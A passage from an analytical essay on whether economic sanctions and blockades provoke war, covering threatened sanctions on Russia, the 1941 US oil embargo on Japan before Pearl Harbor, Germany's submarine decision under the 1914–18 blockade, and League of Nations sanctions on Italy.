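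The Belfer Center's finding and Miller's are compatible. By the time a country issues a specific threat, a standing law may already have deterred the governments that fear sanctions most. Nuclear programmes that never began are hard to count, however. South Korea and Taiwan also stood to lose American military protection as well as trade, so their restraint is weaker evidence that a threat would restrain a rival, which has no such protection to lose.

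### Sanctions that begin only if war does

Mayer and colleagues apply the idea of a threatened cutoff to war, using their model in which a higher combined cost of war makes peace more likely. They ask what would have happened if Western governments, Japan and South Korea had credibly promised in 2021 to impose sanctions on Russia if, and only if, it invaded Ukraine.

In the model, the prospect of consuming less in war than in peace restrains Russia. If it would consume 100 in peace and 95 in war, sanctions that reduce its consumption by 3 only in wartime widen the difference from 5 to 8. Sanctions already in force lower both amounts and leave the difference at 5, or slightly less, because Russia has less foreign trade for a war to interrupt. Mayer and colleagues think this is why the sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea did so little to prevent the invasion.

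One estimate puts the chance of peace in 2021 at 94 percent without any new threat. A credible threat of the sanctions that Western governments adopted against Russia in 2022 would have raised it to 97.5 percent, and a threat of the longer list of banned goods in force by 2024 to nearly 100 percent. Imposing the same sanctions regardless of what Russia did would have made peace slightly less likely.

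The threat has such a large effect because the model starts close to guaranteed peace. By its formula, a 94 percent chance of peace means that the combined cost of war was only about 3 percent too low to rule war out. That starting point depends on the assumption that there was no chance of war in 1995, soon after Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. If there was already some risk in 1995, the threat would have had to raise the cost of war by more in 2021 to rule war out.

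Mayer and colleagues also base the costs of war in their model on the war that followed. Those costs include about one million Russian and 400,000 Ukrainian casualties, and economic losses worth 31 percent of Ukraine's output but only 0.16 percent of Russia's. In the model, war cuts trade between the two countries by 85 percent and their trade with everyone else by 15 percent, the averages for past wars, and the sanctions cut trade in the listed goods by about 64 percent. But by most accounts Russian leaders expected a quick victory, so they would have discounted both the casualties and the sanctions. The model also doesn't allow for Russia building up reserves or finding new partners after it hears the threat.

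A bigger problem is that the model assumes Russia believed the threat of severe sanctions, when getting Russia to believe it was the hard part. American and European leaders warned of such sanctions in the months before the invasion, and Russia invaded anyway. Perhaps it did not believe them, or expected sanctions as mild as those of 2014.

### Speed and breadth

A sudden cutoff gives the target no time to stockpile, and it shows at once that the sender is serious. In many of the environmental disputes that Drezner examined, the target changed its conduct within days of the sanctions taking effect, once it saw that the United States was not bluffing. A gradual cutoff leaves the target with something to lose at each stage, so the sender can still threaten to go further. But it also gives the target time to adapt. A government that loses its best machine tools this year will stockpile and copy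 the ones it expects to lose next year, and may hardly need them by the time the sender cuts them off.

Even a sudden ban takes effect slowly if the target already holds large stocks, which leaves it time to attack.

A broad cutoff hurts the target more than a narrow one, and in Kustra's (2022) model, more severe sanctions make the target more likely to abandon the policy the sender objects to. But a target that has lost most of its trade has little left to lose by going to war. A narrow cutoff avoids this problem, but the sender has to find an input the target cannot replace.

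Senders usually also want as many other countries as possible to join. Yet Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, reports that repeated statistical tests have found either no link between international cooperation and success or a negative one. This may be because senders build large coalitions only for the most difficult disputes. But a sender that wants to deny a rival an input needs every other country that makes it to join.

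### Terms for relief

Clear demands seem to help. In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, threats succeeded more often when the sender stated exactly what the target had to do. This may be partly because senders are more specific when their demands are modest. But public terms can make it humiliating to comply. Drezner notes that in security disputes the target often wants to hide that it gave in, and the sender may want secrecy too if the target is an ally.

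Schelling insisted that a threat has to come with an assurance, and the political scientist Reid Pauly devoted his book *The Art of Coercion* to that assurance. In its introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, he describes an "assurance dilemma" in which whatever a sender does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of relief less believable. For example, writing sanctions into law convinces the target that they will come, but also makes them harder for a president to lift.

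Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The sender may have attached several demands to the same sanctions, other governments may punish the target independently, or the target's concessions may reveal misdeeds that lead to new demands. South Africa's leaders refused to give up their nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected the sanctions to continue as long as apartheid did. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and stopped cooperating. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

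Targets have reason to doubt any promise of relief. The United States withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after long efforts by the United States and Britain to reassure him, and eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow him. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly answers that Iran made its agreement after Qaddafi's fall, so a sender can overcome a bad reputation. One of his own cases fits his argument less well, because Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, when it feared an American invasion, though nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly points out that Iran cut only part of the programme and moved the rest underground.

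Even a sincere promise to lift sanctions may bring little relief if foreign firms are afraid to return. Miller (2019) recommends that governments offer export credits and guarantees, and explain clearly which business will be legal once the sanctions end. He also suggests putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, instead of withholding relief until the target changes its conduct on everything.

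### Other suppliers

A threat to withhold goods is weak if the target can get them elsewhere. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) presents a bargaining model in which the amount that the country making the threat can extract depends partly on how reliably third countries can fill the gap, and partly on how strongly the target's society disapproves of yielding to coercion. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argues that American sanctions became more likely to succeed after the Cold War because the Soviet Union could no longer help their targets.

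Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, studied the same problem for a seller, Russia, which needed other customers for its oil. They treated China and India as a single buyer that could side with Russia, side with the sanctioning countries or act alone. Actual trade best fits the case in which China and India cooperated with Russia, and in that case the sanctions reduced Russia's economic welfare by 0.87 percent. If China and India had acted alone, an embargo could have reduced it by up to 1.45 percent, and if they had joined the sanctions, by up to 2.15 percent. These figures cover only the oil market, and China and India may not have acted as a single buyer.

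Third countries usually charge for their help. Russia sold its oil to India at a discount, so the sanctions still cost it money even though the oil kept flowing. That is a partial success for a sender that wants to impose costs, but a sender that wants to deny the target goods gains much less from a discount or a mark-up, because the target still has them.

A target with another supplier has less reason either to give in or to fight. If the country imposing sanctions then presses a third country to stop trading with the target, as the United States did when it threatened India with tariffs over Russian oil, it may stop trade that gets around its sanctions but leave the target with one fewer alternative to war.

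## Did the oil embargo of 1941 cause the attack on Pearl Harbor?

On 26 July 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's money and property in the United States. American oil shipments to Japan had stopped by 5 August, and on 7 December Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Historians generally agree that the cutoff contributed to the attack, but they disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop the oil and what Japan would have done if shipments had continued.

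### From the war in China to the freeze

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. By 1941 its armies held most of China's coast and industry, but Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government fought on from the interior with the help of American loans. Japan needed American oil, scrap iron and machine tools for the war, so as the fighting continued, Japan grew more dependent on the United States, which wanted the invasion to fail.

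*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes how the United States restricted trade with Japan in steps. In July 1939 the US government gave notice that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty. A year later Congress let the president restrict exports of anything vital to defence, and Roosevelt stopped sales of aviation gasoline and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. He extended the ban to all scrap iron in September 1940, to iron ore and steel in December, and to copper in January 1941.

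Ordinary oil remained on sale, and Japanese buyers obtained licences for large amounts of it. In *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, a State Department memorandum written before the freeze, Yost counted licences granted since July 1940 for about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline. That was more than twice what Japan had normally imported in a year from all countries before the war, and more than half of it had not yet been shipped.

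Japan's leaders thought they could win in China by cutting off its foreign supplies. After Germany defeated France in June 1940, Japan sent troops into northern French Indochina to close a supply route, and in September it signed the Tripartite Pact, an alliance with Germany and Italy. In *The China Card*, Pash quotes ministers and generals defending these moves as ways to end the war in China.

On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders went further and agreed to take bases in southern Indochina. They did so at an imperial conference, where civilian and military leaders presented decisions to the emperor. From those bases, Japanese forces could reach British Malaya, with its tin and rubber, and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), which had the only nearby oil fields that could meet Japan's needs. In the policy paper they adopted, the leaders promised to prepare for war with Britain and the United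 States and not to let the risk of such a war deter them. They made these decisions more than three weeks before the United States froze Japanese assets, which is the main difficulty with blaming the war on the embargo.

### How a limit on oil became a cutoff

Roosevelt had long thought it dangerous to cut off Japan's oil. On 18 July the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked him in cabinet what he would do if Japan moved into southern Indochina. According to Morgenthau's diary, now in FRASER, an online archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the president gave "quite a lecture", saying that stopping all oil would drive the Japanese to the Dutch East Indies and mean war in the Pacific. The cabinet settled on a freeze of Japanese assets, a quota for oil and a ban on the better grades of gasoline.

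Roosevelt also explained his reasoning in public. On 24 July, in *Informal Remarks of President Roosevelt to the Volunteer Participation Committee* (1941), he discussed why Americans on the East Coast had to save gasoline while tankers left for Japan. That afternoon he received the Japanese ambassador, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (Welles, 1941) records that Roosevelt told Nomura the United States had let Japan have oil for more than two years, and warned him that the Dutch and the British would fight if Japan tried to seize oil in the Indies. According to a chronology on ibiblio, an online archive, Roosevelt also offered to arrange an international agreement to keep Indochina neutral if Japan withdrew.

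Roosevelt told his Interior Secretary, Harold Ickes, that the freeze was a noose around Japan's neck that he would jerk now and then. He was trying to keep a threat in reserve.

The freeze required a Treasury licence for any payment involving Japanese money but banned nothing by itself. A Japanese buyer of oil now needed one licence to export the oil and another to release the dollars. In *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, Welles proposed rules for both licences. Japan could still buy ordinary gasoline, lubricants and other oil products up to the quantities it had bought in 1935–36, but officials would refuse to license most other goods. Roosevelt marked the paper "OK". On 1 August, *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs* (Welles, 1941) cancelled the existing export licences. By 11 August the State Department had issued new ones for certain oil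 products to Japan, on condition that the Treasury also issued its licences.

An interdepartmental group, the Foreign Funds Control Committee, controlled the release of Japan's frozen dollars. Its leading member was Dean Acheson, an Assistant Secretary of State who had wanted tougher sanctions for years. A State Department memorandum describes officials considering whether to let Japan spend those dollars while it still had other money in the Americas. They had some reason to consider this, because the Bank of Japan had secretly built up $160 million in New York, enough for three years of American oil, and had rushed to withdraw it in the first half of 1941, according to Vandenbroeck. Acheson rejected every Japanese proposal for paying, so Japan could not pay for the oil it was still permitted to buy. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and oil from the Dutch East Indies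 stopped too.

Outsiders could easily mistake the quota for a ban. The Nelson Evening Mail, a New Zealand newspaper, ran the headline *No Oil for Japan* (1941) above a report that the United States was limiting most oil products to pre-war quantities. JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, still describes the measure as a prohibition on all oil exports, which is formally wrong but matches what Japan experienced.

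The historian Edward Miller emphasises money rather than oil in *Bankrupting the Enemy: The U.S. Financial Siege of Japan Before Pearl Harbor* (2007). The Welles paper gives this view some support, because it recommended that the United States buy no more Japanese silk or gold, which were Japan's main means of earning dollars. Even if Acheson had followed the approved policy exactly, Japan would soon have had trouble paying for its quota. Record estimates that the American, British and Dutch measures together destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

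### The shrinking stockpile

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and Record puts the American share of those imports at 75 to 80 percent, so the United States supplied 68 to 72 percent of all the oil Japan used. Record writes elsewhere that the embargo took away 80 percent of Japan's requirements, which is too high for American oil alone. Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, gives an American share of 82.1 percent of imports in 1941, which would make it about 74 percent of total supply. Once the Dutch had stopped selling too, Japan was left with its own small production and a little oil from the Soviet half of Sakhalin.

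Japan also had an oil stockpile that would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of consumption, and less in a major war. At the imperial conference of 6 September, Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, warned that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942 even with strict limits on civilian use. In November General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, told his colleagues that "two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use".

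These two forecasts are more than a year apart. A stockpile that would last 18 to 24 months in late July would have had about 16 to 23 months left in early September. To run out by the following June or July, Japan would have had to burn oil at roughly one and a half to two and a half times the normal rate. Suzuki's date makes sense for a country at war, while Tojo's is closer to what we would expect if Japan rationed its oil and waited.

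But even on Tojo's figures, Japan could not wait two years before deciding. Its ships would need fuel to conquer the Indies, and more to keep fighting until captured wells were producing and tankers could bring the oil home. Let *S* be the stockpile at the time of the freeze, in months of normal consumption. If war multiplies consumption by *k*, and captured oil takes *m* months to arrive, Japan has to go to war within

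*S* − *km* months of the freeze

Suppose that *S* is 20, that war doubles consumption, and that the first captured oil arrives after eight months. Japan then needs 16 months' worth of oil, at the prewar rate, on the first day of the war, so it can wait only four months, until late November 1941. If the oil arrives after six months, it can wait until late March 1942. The values of *k* and *m* are only illustrations, but Japanese planners had to make the same calculation. Every month of negotiation used up oil that the navy would need if the negotiations failed.

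The naval balance also gave Japan a reason to fight a preventive war, before its position worsened. In late 1941 Japan's navy had about 70 percent of the tonnage of the American navy. Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, because Congress had approved an enormous shipbuilding programme in July 1940. Army Chief of Staff Hajime Sugiyama made the same point about aircraft a month before the attack. American shipbuilding would have lowered the naval ratio even without the oil embargo, so the embargo was not Japan's only reason to think that waiting would weaken it.

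Japan's leaders set their deadlines accordingly. On 6 September they agreed to fight if negotiations did not restore their supplies, and gave the diplomats until mid-October. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe resigned when that date passed. Tojo's government reconsidered whether to go to war, then decided in early November to attack in early December unless the talks succeeded by the end of November. The first ships of the Pearl Harbor force left port on 10 November.

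Japan's leaders hoped to seize the Indies and a ring of Pacific islands, inflict heavy losses and wait for the Americans to tire, perhaps after Germany had beaten Britain. They did not expect to defeat the United States outright. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, said that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. The political scientist Scott Sagan nevertheless considers the decision rational, in the sense that the leaders weighed their options against what they valued. He describes "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". The timing supports him, since they took more than four months after the embargo to attack and revised their deadline more than once. But they hardly examined why the Americans would stop fighting, even though the whole plan depended on it.

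### Why Japan refused the terms

The other repugnant alternative was to accept the American terms. To get its trade back, Japan would have to abandon its alliance with Germany and remove its forces from Indochina and China. On 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull put these demands in a ten-point proposal, now known as the Hull note. He called on Japan to withdraw "all military, naval, air and police forces" from both countries. He didn't say whether China included Manchuria, and Japanese leaders feared that it did.

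Tojo's government had offered much less. In the terms it approved on 5 November, it promised not to advance by force beyond Indochina. In return, the United States was to resume normal trade, supply Japan's petroleum, help it obtain resources from the Indies and stop interfering in the war in China. Roosevelt could hardly accept these terms, because he would have been supplying oil for Japan's war against the Chinese government, which he was supporting.

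Japan's leaders found it hard to leave China. The army had lost about 180,000 dead there and had built its political influence on the war. Russett (1972), in *No Clear and Present Danger*, thinks the army's high command would not have tolerated a withdrawal. Extreme nationalists had murdered several politicians in the 1930s for being too conciliatory. Tojo feared that a concession over China might set off a revolt. When Konoe resigned, Tojo proposed a prince as the next prime minister, arguing that only a member of the imperial family could make peace and still control the army.

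Japan's leaders also expected that one concession would lead to others. In a paper for the September conference, the army and navy ministries predicted that the United States would demand "more and more concessions" as it grew stronger. If Japan gave up its position on the mainland, it would still depend on American oil, which Washington could cut off again. Hull's note offered no protection against another cutoff.

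There were two chances to avoid the choice. The first came in August, when Konoe proposed to meet Roosevelt in person. Eugene Dooman, a diplomat at the American embassy in Tokyo, later recalled Konoe telling him that the emperor had agreed to order a withdrawal from China once the two leaders had a deal. Pash thinks the meeting might well have prevented the war. He admits that most historians disagree, and his best evidence is Dooman's memory of a private conversation. Konoe had also promised the army that he would lead Japan into war if the meeting failed, which was Tojo's condition for accepting the plan.

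The second chance was a temporary agreement proposed in November, under which Japan would leave southern Indochina and the United States would restore some trade. The heads of the American army and navy favoured it because they wanted more time to reinforce the Philippines. Chiang objected furiously, and Ickes wrote in his diary that he would have resigned over it. Hull dropped it and sent his note instead. The note ended the negotiations, but it did not cause the decision to attack, which Tojo's government had made conditionally three weeks earlier.

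### Did Roosevelt intend the cutoff?

*1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024), a Korean study of how the freeze on Japanese assets became an embargo, summarises the two explanations that most historians accept. Irvine Anderson argued that the president and his advisers wanted to keep selling oil, but that a "bureaucratic tangle" prevented it. Jonathan Utley agreed that they wanted to keep selling, but blamed Acheson for imposing an embargo on his own initiative.

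Lehmann thinks the cutoff was deliberate. In his account, the United States had encouraged Japan to rely on American oil since the 1920s, partly to gain a share of the oil fields in the Indies and influence over Britain and the Netherlands. By 1941 this reliance let Roosevelt control what would trigger a war. The confusing licence system then let him stop the oil without announcing it, so that Japan would use up its reserves while waiting for an answer. Lehmann points out that Welles told officials to take no action on Japanese applications for "a week or so". He also quotes Winston Churchill, who met Roosevelt in August and reported that the president would keep the economic measures "in full force" while negotiating to gain time.

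The documents favour the older explanations of events in July. If Roosevelt had been planning a secret embargo, he would have had little reason to argue against one in front of his cabinet, or to approve an oil quota in a confidential paper. But under the same paper, Acheson's committee was to keep holding oil applications for the time being, which gave Acheson his opportunity.

Lehmann's case is stronger for the months that followed. After meeting Churchill, Roosevelt discovered that no oil was leaving for Japan, and he let the cutoff stand. Record suggests he did not want to seem to retreat, had come to think war inevitable, or needed the support of the cabinet members who wanted a tougher policy, but nobody knows which. But if Roosevelt wanted to delay the war, as Lehmann believes, a total cutoff was a strange way to do it, because he had predicted it would bring war on. A quota would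 probably have gained him more time. The secrecy did not help much either. On 29 July, three days after the freeze, Japan's planning board concluded that the country had to make a final decision immediately.

Waldo Heinrichs offers another motive. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and he thinks Roosevelt toughened his policy to keep Japan from joining the attack. Lehmann objects that Roosevelt acted only after Japan had chosen to expand south. But Japan had only postponed an attack on the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt might still have wanted to prevent it.

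The officials who tightened the freeze did not believe they were starting a war. Acheson said that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, had warned in 1939 that sanctions would not defeat Japan, and in November 1941 he wrote that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield. In a message that ibiblio files under 24 July, the Japanese government warned its diplomats that a freeze could hasten "the worst situation". Acheson was right that the war would be a disaster for Japan, but he wrongly assumed that its leaders would therefore prefer the American terms.

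### Would Japan have attacked anyway?

The fairest comparison is between the embargo and the quota that Roosevelt had approved. By July 1941 the United States had been restricting trade with Japan for a year, so unrestricted trade was no longer a realistic alternative.

There is good reason to think Japan would have gone to war even with the quota. Its leaders had approved preparations on 2 July. Yamamoto had been planning the Pearl Harbor attack since the beginning of the year, and by the spring the army and navy staffs had agreed that an advance into the south-west Pacific would mean war with the United States. The war in China was no closer to an end, and the American fleet was growing. Record, who blames the embargo for provoking Japan, also writes that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941 given the scale of Japanese ambitions.

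But these preparations did not mean Japan had decided to start a war. It took southern Indochina without a fight, by pressing the French authorities to agree, and on 2 July its leaders had not set a date for attacking anyone. Some of them wanted to fight the Soviet Union instead. Yoshimichi Hara, who usually spoke for the emperor at these conferences, called the German invasion of that country "the chance of a lifetime" and wanted Japan to attack from the east. The leaders agreed on a deadline only after the oil had stopped, and in their November proposals they still asked for oil. Russett concludes that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo.

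This order of events also fits Copeland's theory, since Japan's leaders negotiated first and chose war when they lost hope of getting oil on terms they could accept. Nobody knows whether a believable offer of oil would have stopped the preparations, because the United States did not make one. Japan probably lost its oil because it was trying to build an empire, and it would probably have kept some of the oil if it had stayed out of southern Indochina. That makes Japan responsible for the crisis, but it does not show that Japan would have attacked in December if the oil had kept coming.

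The embargo explains why Japan attacked the Indies better than why it attacked Hawaii. Japan might have seized the Dutch and British colonies and left American territory alone. Roosevelt would then have had to ask Congress to go to war for European empires, and in August the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote. Japan's navy insisted that the Americans would fight alongside Britain anyway, and that the Philippines and the fleet in Hawaii threatened the route to the south. The navy may have been right about American intentions, since Roosevelt privately promised the British ambassador armed support early in December, although he could not have been sure that Congress would agree. Roosevelt had kept the fleet at Pearl Harbor since 1940 to deter Japan, which also put it where Yamamoto could attack it.

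The cutoff backfired as an attempt to deter a southward advance, and it failed to get Japan out of China. It was more successful at denying Japan fuel. Japan captured the oil fields but could not protect the sea route home, and by 1943 fuel shortages were limiting how far its ships and aircraft could go. Those shortages were mostly due to the Allied forces that made the route unsafe, and they came only with the war that Roosevelt had wanted to avoid.

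The evidence is strongest for the claim that the cutoff determined when the war began. With a quota instead of a cutoff, Japan would have had less reason to decide by the end of November. Its leaders were counting on a German victory in Europe, and the Soviet army began its counter-offensive outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor. By the spring of 1942 they would have had a weakened ally and faced a larger American fleet and a better-defended Philippines. They might have decided they had missed their chance. Or, if Germany had recovered, they might have used the American oil to attack the Soviet Union.

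## What did other long blockades and embargoes provoke?

Japan went to war four months after losing its American oil, but few cutoffs provoke escalation so quickly. Germany had been under an Allied blockade for more than two years when it decided to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, which brought the United States into the First World War. In the 1930s Italy, Germany and Japan prepared for cutoffs that other countries had mostly only discussed. The West withheld much of its best technology from the Soviet bloc for four decades without provoking a war.

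### Germany under blockade, 1914–18

When war broke out in 1914, Britain used its stronger navy to stop Germany's seaborne trade. Germany had imported about a fifth of its calories before the war, and its industries needed foreign minerals such as manganese. In the first months of the war, Germany still got some goods through neutral countries. The United States, the most powerful neutral, did not seriously challenge the blockade and went on selling to Britain and its allies.

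Weekly meat consumption in Germany fell from 1,050 grams a head to 135 as the war continued, according to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*. The German authorities blamed the blockade for 763,000 deaths, but in *The Rise of Sanctions as a Tool of Modern War* (Bashir, 2023), the historian Nicholas Mulder calls 300,000 to 400,000 a more responsible estimate. Even that may attribute too many deaths to the blockade, because mobilisation also cut Germany's own harvests. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, estimate that Germany lost three to five times as much home-grown food as imported food. They think Germany could have survived the blockade fairly easily if it had not also been fighting on several fronts.

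Germany tried to break the blockade at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 and failed. It also tried to blockade Britain with submarines. *Choosing Unrestricted Submarine Warfare, 1916-1917* (Gay, 2026) explains the legal problem this raised. Under the laws of war, a warship had to stop an unarmed merchant ship, search it and make sure the crew were safe before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this risked gunfire and ramming, and Britain sent out armed ships disguised as merchant ships to catch it. Submarine captains therefore had good reason to attack without warning. They also had good reason to attack neutral ships, which carried goods to Britain too. Germany tried both in 1915 and 1916, but often backed off when American deaths, such as those on the liner *Lusitania*, caused a crisis with Washington.

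On 22 December 1916 the chief of the German naval staff, Admiral Holtzendorff (1916), sent the army command a memorandum in favour of dropping all restrictions. He counted the shipping that kept Britain supplied, which came to 6.75 million tons of British ships, 0.9 million tons belonging to Britain's allies and about 3 million tons of neutral ships. He put the total at roughly 10.75 million. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month and to frighten two-fifths of the neutral ships into staying away. After five months, the share of Britain's shipping lost would be

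(5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3) / 10.75 = 4.2 / 10.75 ≈ 39 percent

If the submarines kept to the existing restrictions, he expected them to sink only 400,000 tons a month and frighten nobody. He thought Britain would then lose about 18 percent and could survive that. He promised that a loss of 39 percent would force it to ask for peace within five months.

The timing depended on wheat. Harvests had been poor in North America, so Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. Holtzendorff wanted to start by 1 February and finish before the new harvest in August. He called war with the United States a very serious matter, but he thought the Americans could not ship many troops in time and would not fight on alone once Britain had given up. If Germany missed this chance, he expected only "mutual exhaustion" and the end of its future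 as a world power.

Germany's leaders approved the plan on 9 January 1917. The day before, Field Marshal Hindenburg had said that the army fully expected war with America and that "the situation cannot get any worse". The United States broke off relations on 3 February and entered the war on 6 April.

The submarines sank as much as the admiral had promised. According to Herwig, they averaged about 630,000 tons a month for the first four months and 506,000 for the next two, or just over three million tons in the first five. But Britain did not ask for peace, because the memorandum was wrong about the effect of such losses. Britain needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry, and the government gave grain priority over other cargoes. It also ploughed up grassland, mixed other flours into bread and introduced mild rationing, which the German experts had thought the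 British too undisciplined to accept. Once merchant ships sailed in escorted convoys, 393 out of 95,000 were lost on the Atlantic crossing.

Holtzendorff was right that American troops would be slow to arrive. Only 225,000 had reached France by the end of 1917, but half a million were at the front by the summer of 1918. Nearly half of the troops the US Navy escorted across the Atlantic sailed in German liners that the war had stranded in American ports. Holtzendorff had expected the liners' crews to wreck them.

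#### Would Germany have done it without the blockade?

Germany was already at war, so the blockade could at most have provoked it to widen the war. Much of the case for using submarines would have held without the blockade. Germany's enemies had more people and more wealth, and American goods were reaching them, so a long war would have favoured them even if Germans had eaten well. The German battle fleet had been idle for most of the war, and the navy wanted to prove its usefulness. Admiral Tirpitz had threatened a submarine blockade in an interview in November 1914, long before the worst of the hunger, though he presented it as a reply to British attempts to starve Germany. The memorandum of December 1916 is almost entirely about British ships and food, and hardly mentions shortages in Germany.

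The blockade did make the gamble more attractive. According to Herwig, many Germans wanted to retaliate against Britain for it, and many feared that the country could not survive another winter of war. German leaders also believed that Britain had broken the law by stopping neutral trade, and that Germany should not be the only country to obey it. The blockade had also cut Germany off from American goods such as food and cotton, so its leaders had little trade with the United States left to lose and less reason to hesitate.

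Waiting would have helped Germany, because revolution broke out in Russia in March 1917 and part of the French army mutinied that spring. If shortages had not made German leaders feel that time was short, they might have waited until the summer, when they would have had less reason to risk war with the United States. They also had an alternative that winter, since their own government had encouraged President Wilson to mediate. The vice-chancellor, Karl Helfferich, had repeatedly attacked the navy's figures. So the blockade probably had more effect on when Germany took the risk than on whether it would ever have taken it.

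The blockade did not backfire on Britain, although Germany's escalation in response was dangerous. The blockade was meant to weaken Germany, and the escalation gave Britain the ally it most needed, the United States.

### The League of Nations and the sanctions on Italy

The League of Nations' founding covenant included the threat of another blockade. Article 16 required members to cut off all trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of the covenant.

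The threat of sanctions worked on small states. Farrell (2022), in *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions*, credits it with deterring Yugoslavia from war against Albania in 1921 and Greece from military action against Bulgaria in 1925. Mulder's history of sanctions, *The Economic Weapon* (2022), covers both disputes, and the essay *Revisiting Interwar Global Economic Governance* concludes from it that the threat seemed to work only on small states, not on imperial powers. Broadberry and Harrison's explanation is that the small states had no powerful allies and faced an overwhelming coalition, so they could not find other suppliers or hope to win a war. Italy, which was in a better position, bombarded the Greek island of Corfu in 1923 and escaped sanctions.

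Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and 52 of the League of Nations' 58 members applied sanctions. They banned sales of arms and some war materials to Italy, but not oil. They also refused it credit and stopped buying its exports, so that it would gradually run out of foreign currency. British and French officials were counting on the summer rains to hold up the Italian army while the sanctions took effect, but Italy used chemical weapons and won before the rains came. Its economy suffered badly, and Mussolini's government coped by rationing and by forcing down prices and wages.

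Italy's invasion of Ethiopia came before the sanctions, so they cannot have provoked it. Their effect on Italy's alliances is easier to see. For much of the 1930s, Western governments had seen Mussolini as a counterweight to Hitler. Mulder argues that the sanctions made Italy more dependent on German trade, which forced Mussolini to follow Hitler into the Second World War in June 1940, much earlier than he would have liked. Broadberry and Harrison also think "half-hearted sanctions" helped bring the two countries together. But shared ambitions drew them together as well, and Mussolini had invaded knowing that Britain and France might turn against him.

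The League's sanctions pushed Italy towards Germany without saving Ethiopia. If the League had done nothing, Italy would still have taken Ethiopia but might have stayed apart from Germany for longer. Stronger action might have stopped the war. Farrell suggests that faster and harsher measures could have worked, or that the League could have sent Ethiopia money and supplies instead of only denying them to Italy. Britain and France held back because they feared that Italy would attack their own empires.

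### Did fear of blockade cause the Second World War?

Mulder thinks the League's sanctions did the most damage in countries not yet under them. He argues that leaders in Germany, Italy and Japan remembered the blockade of 1914–18 and expected to suffer another. They tried to make their economies self-sufficient, found they lacked essential raw materials, and became more inclined to conquer places that had them. Their conquests brought new threats of sanctions, which made the search for raw materials seem more urgent. In *The Economic Weapon*, an essay on Mulder's book, the historian Adam Tooze quotes its phrase for this state of mind, "temporal claustrophobia", the sense that time was running out.

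Germany had the largest programme. German chemists had learned to make petrol by treating coal with hydrogen at high pressure and temperature. The fuel cost several times as much as imported petrol, so companies would not make much of it without help. In December 1933 the Nazi government guaranteed the chemical company IG Farben a price for its synthetic petrol. The Four-Year Plan of 1936, under Hermann Göring, expanded the synthetic fuel plants and also paid for synthetic rubber and the mining of low-grade German iron ore. During the war, the fuel plants supplied most of Germany's aviation petrol, until Allied bombers wrecked them in 1944.

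These programmes did not make Germany, Italy or Japan safe. As Broadberry and Harrison explain, governments first gave up the imports that were easiest to replace. Their remaining imports were increasingly goods they could not produce at any price, such as high-quality iron ore for Germany and oil for Japan. They imported less, but losing what they still imported would hurt them more. Civilians had also already given up some of what they could otherwise have sacrificed in wartime. A government that still felt exposed after all this might well look for foreign mines and oil fields to seize.

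#### Harrison's criticisms

The economic historian Mark Harrison finds Mulder's argument largely persuasive, but he objects that Mulder does not separate the blockade's effects on Germany from those of combat and mobilisation. He also thinks Mulder should have been more puzzled about why, if blockades are so deadly, submarines failed to starve Britain, which relied more on imported food than any other country. Part of the answer is that even an essential good has inessential uses, as the economist Mancur Olson pointed out. As a rich country, Britain was using plenty of land, ships and labour for things it could give up, so it could replace lost imports without going hungry.

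These are good objections to the idea that the blockade defeated Germany. They are weaker against an argument about fear, because leaders act on what they believe, and Mulder himself says that people exaggerated the blockade's effects. German nationalists did this to discredit the peace settlement, and supporters of the League to frighten future aggressors.

*Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2026) also explains the timing of the aggression differently. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League powers were committed to disarming, and when Italy invaded Ethiopia, Britain and France had barely begun to rearm. The aggressors could see that their opponents were weak but might grow stronger, which was reason enough to hurry, with or without sanctions. Broadberry and Harrison compare sanctions without military strength to "one hand clapping".

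#### Which came first?

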